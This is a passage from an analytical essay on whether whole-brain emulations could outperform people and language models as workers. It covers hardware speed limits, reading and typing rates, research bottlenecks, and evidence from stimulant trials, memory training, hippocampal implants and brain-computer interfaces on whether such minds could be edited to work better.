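Hanson's much wider range, up to a million times human speed, assumes highly parallel hardware designed for emulation. The ceiling of about five times human speed applies to general-purpose chips already on sale. Both estimates could be right for the periods they describe.

Engineers would have to improve memory, arithmetic and communication together. More memory per chip alone would reduce the number of chips and therefore the cost, but each chip would have more neurons to update. With ten times the memory and no faster arithmetic, one step would take about 110 microseconds, and the emulation would run slightly slower than a person.

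Developers could make an emulation run faster by using a simpler model of each neuron or longer time steps in the simulation. But nobody knows how much detail an emulation can lose and still behave like the original person.

The requirement to synchronise all the chips at every step may be easier to relax. Signals between distant parts of a brain often take several milliseconds to arrive, so chips that simulate distant parts may not need to exchange messages every tenth of a millisecond. If they exchanged messages once per millisecond of brain time instead, each exchange could take ten times as long.

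BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, has 512 neuron circuits that run about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons. Continuously changing voltages represent each neuron's state, so no program has to calculate it step by step. The chip is good evidence that a 1,000-fold speed-up is physically possible for a single neuron, but much weaker evidence that it is possible for the 86 billion connected neurons of a human brain.

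The speed of light makes the top of Hanson's range look much harder to reach. If a signal has five milliseconds to cross the brain at normal speed, it has five nanoseconds at a speed-up of a million, and light travels only 1.5 metres in that time. The emulation and its cooling would have to fit into a space about that size. A mature industry might manage that, but a speed-up in the single digits is a better assumption for the first emulations.

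### How fast language models read and write

A language model can process its input tokens in parallel but normally has to produce its reply one token at a time, so it reads much faster than it writes. In 2026, large models typically write about 50 to 200 tokens a second for each user. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that OpenAI released that February, writes more than 1,000 a second on specialised chips.

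Reading speeds are harder to compare because they depend on the hardware and on how many users share it. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that one eight-chip server processed an average of about 73,700 input tokens a second. That figure combines many users' texts and includes passages the system had already processed and stored, so the server would process a single new document more slowly.

People read an average of 238 words a minute and type 51. At 0.75 words per token, these rates give the following speeds for an emulation.

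| Speed-up | Reading, tokens per second | Typing, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 26 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 5,300 | 1,100 |

An emulation would have to run about 90 times faster than a person to type as fast as a language model that writes 100 tokens a second. At five times human speed, the emulation would take eight minutes to type a 2,000-word memo that the model would write in about half a minute. Dictating would help, since people speak more than three times as fast as they type, but the emulation would still be slower. At 1,000 times human speed, it would write about as fast as the fastest language models.

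The comparison somewhat overstates the models' speed, because they do much of their reasoning by writing. A model that wrote 20,000 tokens of reasoning before the memo would take more than three minutes longer.

The difference also matters less in jobs that involve waiting on outside processes. If such processes set the pace for half the work, an infinitely fast rival needs only about 17 percent less time than an emulation running at five times human speed. But this is hardly a reason to buy the emulation, because it would finish the same job only 1.7 times as fast as a living scientist, who costs far less.

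### Where faster research gets stuck

There are no fast emulations to study, but AI is already speeding up the thinking part of research, which gives some idea of how faster thinking affects the rest of the process. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science can be done entirely on a computer, from the first idea to the final check. In most other sciences, abundant reasoning would make physical evidence and validation the harder constraints.

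In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report signs of this from a survey of 637 scientists. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, which would be a speed-up of about 1.2 times in a 45-hour week. Around 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data, and 41 percent said they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses.

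Checking takes time too. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89 percent of surveyed scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46 percent spent more than a quarter. An emulation could do some checks at its own speed, such as following an argument or looking for an error in a program, but it couldn't speed up a test of what a protein does in a living animal. Hall adds that the survey recruited people through online panels, so it may have included too many frequent AI users. The scientists also estimated their own time savings, which people often do badly.

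In *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's economists modelled how much further AI might raise scientific output. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), they estimated that output in computational fields would roughly double with current AI and rise up to 16-fold in the most favourable scenario, with laboratory work holding back biology and chemistry. By Amdahl's formula, a 16-fold ceiling corresponds to about 6 percent of the work being externally paced.

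AI research experiments run on computers but still take time. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) compares three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | One week | One year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | All average for a leading AI company | Mixed | All among the world's best |

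They guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's week of work. They argue that if slower, fewer and less able researchers would set a company back that much, faster, more numerous and better ones should speed it up by a similar factor. They put the gain for AutomatedCorp at 10 times or more, with a best guess of 20.

Even the best guess is well below the 50-fold increase in speed, though AutomatedCorp also has 50 times as many researchers. Under Amdahl's law, a gain of 20 implies that roughly 3 to 5 percent of AI research is externally paced, and a gain of 10 implies 8 to 10 percent.

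The weak point is the assumption that speeding research up would help about as much as slowing it down would hurt. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, where losing 99 percent of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. They doubt that AI research is like this, since the field has kept progressing while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years. But the field had those years to adapt, while SlowCorp, suddenly given one week, would still be using methods designed for a year. SlowCorp might do much better if the whole field had always worked at its pace, and if so, the comparison exaggerates how much speed matters.

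The 50-fold speed also includes a factor of three for working around the clock, plus some allowance for better coordination. An emulation that slept and took breaks would need a higher running speed to get as much done.

AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* gave a wider range, from 2 to 20 times faster with abundant AI labour, and stressed how uncertain they were. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two main obstacles. A fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Better algorithms could speed up experiments and training, so quick thinkers might reduce their own waiting time.

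Money can also reduce waiting. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) models a laboratory that can move its budget to whatever is holding it up. If infinitely capable AI took over 25 percent of the research tasks that people now do, progress per dollar would rise at most fourfold. If it took over 90 percent, progress per dollar could rise 225-fold, far above the tenfold limit that Amdahl's law gives when a tenth of the work is externally paced. The main reason is that the laboratory moves the money it saves on thinking to the remaining tasks.

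If a fast emulation's cost rises in proportion to its speed, it would not free up money for experiments, because the laboratory would pay as much as before for the same amount of thinking. Even a laboratory that did save money could only run more experiments at once. It could not make a two-month cell culture finish sooner.

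## Whether the limits could be edited out

Running an emulation faster doesn't change its brain. But the brain is stored as numbers, and an operator could change any of them, which no surgeon can do for a living person. On this view, emulations would start with slow reading and a small working memory, but every later version could improve on both.

### Experimenting on copies

An operator might not need to understand the brain to improve it. Shulman suggests that an operator who tests teaching methods on many copies could also test software edits that imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these edits to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the operator would delete the failures and build on the few copies that did better.

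Copies would make better experimental subjects than people. Suppose a simulated drug raises test scores by 0.12 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a trial needs about

subjects in each group = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

To detect a drug effect of 0.12 standard deviations, a trial needs about 1,090 people who take the drug and as many who don't. Copies of one brain snapshot would vary much less than different people do. If their scores varied only a fifth as much, the same improvement would be 0.6 of their standard deviation, and 44 copies in each group would be enough.

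At the forecasters' central estimate of $5,300 per subjective hour, a one-hour test of 88 copies would cost about $470,000. But Sotala suggests testing copies over an extended period, because some changes could cause problems that appear only later. Running 88 copies for a subjective year would cost about $4 billion. An operator could therefore afford to test many changes briefly but very few thoroughly, at least until hardware became much cheaper.

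The improvements might build on one another, since an emulated neuroscientist who became slightly better at research could help find the next one. Sotala also thinks extra parallel hardware might provide something like a larger working memory, letting a mind consider more at once. People with larger brains tend to be somewhat more intelligent, which is weak evidence that adding neurons would help, though someone would still have to work out how to connect them.

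### How editable a brain is

Sotala concludes that nearly all the advantages of digital minds, apart from better hardware and copying, depend on how easy those minds are to modify. Engineers can design AI to be easy to understand and change, but an emulation would inherit the structure of the brain, which nobody designed that way. Sotala also cites Richard Loosemore's argument that it may be impossible to calculate a whole mind's behaviour from the behaviour of its parts. If so, engineers with a perfect model of every neuron still couldn't work out from it which ones to change, though they could search by trial and error.

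Hanson assumes that brains will stay too poorly understood to allow more than a limited set of tweaks, but his scenario still includes about 1,000 useful ones. If each raised output by 0.1 percent and the gains all compounded, output would be about 2.7 times as high. If each added only 0.01 percent, the total gain would be about 10 percent.

Hanson argued in 1994 that changes inside the brain would probably be difficult because evolution mostly left old brain systems alone and added new abilities by wrapping new systems around them. The cerebellum, for example, holds most of the brain's neurons and is best known for controlling movement, but it may be hard to delete even from a worker without a body. Zheng and Meister note that parts of it help with thinking and exchange signals with the prefrontal cortex.

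Small chemical changes alter how people learn and feel. Common antidepressants change emotional responses, and the anxiety drugs called benzodiazepines impair the formation of new memories. A difference of one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. Yet people who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. These findings suggest that the brain's moment-to-moment signalling is fairly robust, while the processes that govern learning and mood are delicate. An edit that looked harmless in a one-hour test might therefore change the person noticeably over a year.

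This sensitivity is also mildly encouraging for Shulman's proposal because small edits can have large effects, but finding edits that improve performance is difficult.

### What drugs do for healthy people

The best evidence on whether these limits could be edited out comes from drugs that students and employees take to work better. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies of three stimulants in people who had slept normally. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a similar analysis of 87 studies of working memory training. The last column of the table shows where each effect would move someone who started at the 50th percentile.

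| Treatment | Type of task | Effect, in standard deviations | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | All tasks | 0.12 | 55th |
| Modafinil | Updating working memory | 0.28 | 61st |
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | All tasks | 0.21 | 58th |
| Methylphenidate (Ritalin) | Recall | 0.43 | 67th |
| Dextroamphetamine | All tasks | None found | 50th |
| Memory training | Tasks like those practised | 0.8 | 79th |
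| Memory training | Other working-memory tasks | 0.3 | 62nd |
| Memory training | Reasoning, reading and arithmetic | Under 0.1 | Below 54th |

Even the drug effects in the table may be overstated. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, a separate analysis of 48 studies, found signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished.

Better scores on short memory tests also don't guarantee better work. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people each of the three drugs and a placebo on separate days. The participants had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. They found the best set about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change this. The drugs made them work longer and move more items in and out, but each move achieved less. On methylphenidate,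 they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo.

People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to be worse than average on the drugs, apparently because their choices became more random. That should worry an employer who plans to copy only the most talented people. Hard workers may also gain less motivation. *Effects of methamphetamine on human effort task performance* reports that a single dose increased effort most in people who had made the least effort without it.

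Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, gave 75 students four short texts to study and an exam the next day. Students who took the drug before studying or before the exam did not get significantly better grades than those who took only placebos. With about 25 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. It rules out a dramatic improvement but could have missed one of the size Roberts and colleagues found.

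Stimulants may help tired people more than rested ones. In *Caffeine and modafinil counteract sleep deprivation through distinct neurocognitive pathways*, modafinil more than made up for the effect of 36 hours without sleep on a working-memory task. But an operator can already get a rested worker by starting an emulation from a rested snapshot.

The drug results understate what editing an emulation could achieve in one respect, because a drug spreads through the whole body and doctors have to avoid damaging the heart or liver. An emulation's operator could change one type of neuron in one brain area, adjust the strength of the change to suit a particular person, and try again a thousand times. Still, nothing in the drug evidence suggests that a large improvement is close.

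### Training and memory implants

Training is safer than changing brain chemistry, but people mostly get better at what they practise. Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024), in *Can we enhance working memory?*, note that higher scores on tasks like those practised may only mean that people are using their existing mental resources more efficiently. They also note that the improvements in the 87-study analysis were smaller when the comparison group did a placebo training programme than when it did nothing. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* combined six earlier analyses and found a small improvement in working memory itself.

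Typical memory-training programmes last only 10 or 12 hours, whereas an emulation could practise for subjective years and then be copied a million times. But the benefit of more practice might not extend to other tasks. After about 230 hours of practice, one student could recall 79 digits but still only about six letters.

Some researchers have tried to improve memory more directly, using electrodes in the hippocampus, a brain area that helps form new memories. They record the patterns of activity there when a patient remembers something successfully, then stimulate the same area with those patterns while the patient learns something new. According to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, the first human trial improved performance by about 35 percent in eight patients with epilepsy or brain injury. It is not yet clear how far this result applies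 to other patients and tasks.

A later paper, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tested fixed patterns for particular categories of image. Performance changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and category. Over a third of those changes were declines, and the rest were improvements.

Timing also seems to matter. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* describes a system that stimulated another area at the side of the brain, but only when a patient's brain activity suggested that learning was going badly. Recall improved by about 10 percent. Stimulation at random times didn't help, although the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

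An emulation would be much easier to work on than these patients. Implants record from a tiny fraction of a patient's neurons, while an operator could read and change every neuron in an emulation. A pattern of activity might also transfer from one brain to another. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* reports that activity recorded from trained rats improved the memory of untrained ones.

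But the human trials involved patients, many with impaired memory, and tested whether they could recognise or recall something later. None showed that a healthy person could hold more than about four chunks in mind at once.

### A direct link to a computer

Another possibility is to leave the brain unchanged and connect it directly to a computer. Elon Musk has said this is the purpose of his company Neuralink, because communicating through fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through such a link at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

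Results so far fit this prediction. An implant that decodes imagined handwriting reached 90 characters a minute in 2021, or 1.5 bits a second at one bit per character. A speech implant reached 62 words a minute in 2023, or about 5 bits a second by the same method. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using a mouse.

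This is weak support, because current implants would be slow even if the brain were fast. Paradromics, another implant company, reported more than 200 bits a second in 2025, but by playing tones to sheep and identifying the tones from activity in the animals' hearing areas. The test measured how much information the device can pick up from neurons, and the sheep did not have to decide anything.

An emulation would test the prediction much better because it doesn't need electrodes. If Zheng and Meister are right, a direct link would make an average typist at most about two and a half times faster, because average typing already uses about 4 of the 10 bits a second. Reading would improve even less, since the main bottleneck is probably how the brain processes language.

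Software can let people do more with each bit they send. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could control a robot with a few words if the robot predicted the most likely requests. An emulated lawyer could similarly tell a language model, "Yes, but cap it at two million." That reply contains about 30 bits and would take three seconds to send at 10 bits a second. Dictating the resulting 150-word clause at the same rate would take 75 seconds.

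### What an emulation adds to its tools

Giving an ordinary emulation good AI tools would be much cheaper and safer than editing its brain. Hanson argued in 1994 that low wages would lead employers to use more labour and fewer computer aids. Computers would also seem slow to fast emulations, so he expected emulations to use computers less than people do, though still a lot.

Forecasters expect one subjective hour of emulation to cost $5,300. At the current price of the language model V4-Pro, the same money would cover reading about three billion tokens, which would take a person about 160,000 hours. An employer would therefore want to give the model every task it could do acceptably and use the emulation only for the rest.

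Experiments with living people give some idea of what that might be. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to help. In one experiment, people identified 81 percent of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. When the AI was better, adding people tended to make the result worse. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 percent accurate, people were 55 percent accurate, and the combination was 69 percent accurate.

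More recent studies have had mixed results. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported in 2025 that among 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, one person with AI developed product ideas about as well as two people without it. In a METR trial published the same year, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, but the second is still a reason to measure a team's results instead of relying on its members' impressions.

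An emulation would therefore be most useful where it could recognise the AI's mistakes. In October 2026 most of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed some human help. But there will probably be fewer such tasks as AI improves. In 1994 Hanson thought computer add-ons without a brain inside couldn't do nearly as much, which is now false for a growing list of tasks.

AI tools make the emulation's slow reading much less of a problem, but a living person can use the same tools. If a merger needs five hours of expert judgement on top of what AI can do, a senior professional at $200 an hour costs $1,000 and the emulation costs $26,500. The emulation would have an advantage if the client needed the answer sooner than a person could give it, or wanted a hundred copies of a scarce expert at once.

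### If editing is hard, and if it is easy

One argument holds that no emulation could be both free of human limits and recognisably human, so emulations might not benefit as workers even if engineers learned to edit brains. If editing were easy, employers would want a worker who never lost patience with rude customers, entered figures without moving imaginary fingers, and worked without pay or sleep. After enough of these changes, the worker would no longer be an emulation of anyone. If editing were hard, employers would get a recognisable person with all the usual limits.

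The argument is too strong, because many useful changes would leave the person much as before. An emulation that could search a recording of every conversation it had ever had would be no less human than someone with a diary and a telephone. Letting it control a machine directly, rather than through a simulated hand, needn't alter its character either. But nobody knows how to keep a mind on task without losing the useful ideas that come from wandering.

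The possible middle range looks different for each kind of limit.

| Limit | Changes that would probably leave the same person | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reading and typing | AI summaries, short commands, a direct link | Slow understanding of any text the emulation reads itself |
| Small working memory | Notes, searchable recordings | About four chunks in mind at once |
| Lost hours | Rested snapshots, simulated stimulants, perhaps less need for sleep | Some fatigue in copies that run for a long time |
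| Passing knowledge between copies | Shared notes and recordings | Separate memories in each copy |

Most of these changes are tools or ways of using snapshots, not edits to the brain. Of the limits, direct editing seems most likely to reduce lost hours. Sotala, following Shulman, suggests editing out the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. This would add little for short jobs, because using rested copies already avoids most of the lost hours. It would help more with a worker who runs continuously and learns on the job.

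Temporary edits are a promising compromise. An operator could give a copy a simulated stimulant, let it work for an hour, and end it, leaving the original snapshot unchanged. Long-term side effects wouldn't matter, so the operator could skip the $4 billion test. The method would suit checking contracts better than getting to know a client, since whatever the copy learned would be lost when it ended.

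Heavier editing would not make an emulation worthless either. An employer who wants contracts checked does not care whether the emulation is still the same person, though someone buying a particular person's judgement does. The altered mind would be another kind of AI, and an expensive one unless the edits also made it much cheaper to run. Language models, by contrast, can already be retrained and tested without worrying about what a brain will tolerate.

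Strong AI might also undermine Hanson's assumption that brains will stay poorly understood, because it could help neuroscientists find out how brains work. But the same AI would already be competing with emulations for jobs.

Moderate editing might not last. Shulman warns that in a fiercely competitive market, a small gain in productivity could determine which emulations survive, so operators might adopt changes that risk insanity or altered values. Sotala adds that a mind can lose the wish to undo a harmful change. For example, an emulation that made itself believe its dead friends were alive might not want to be corrected. Moderate editing would probably last longest in jobs like the copied judge's, where clients pay for the original person and have reason to check that the copy still decides as the judge would.
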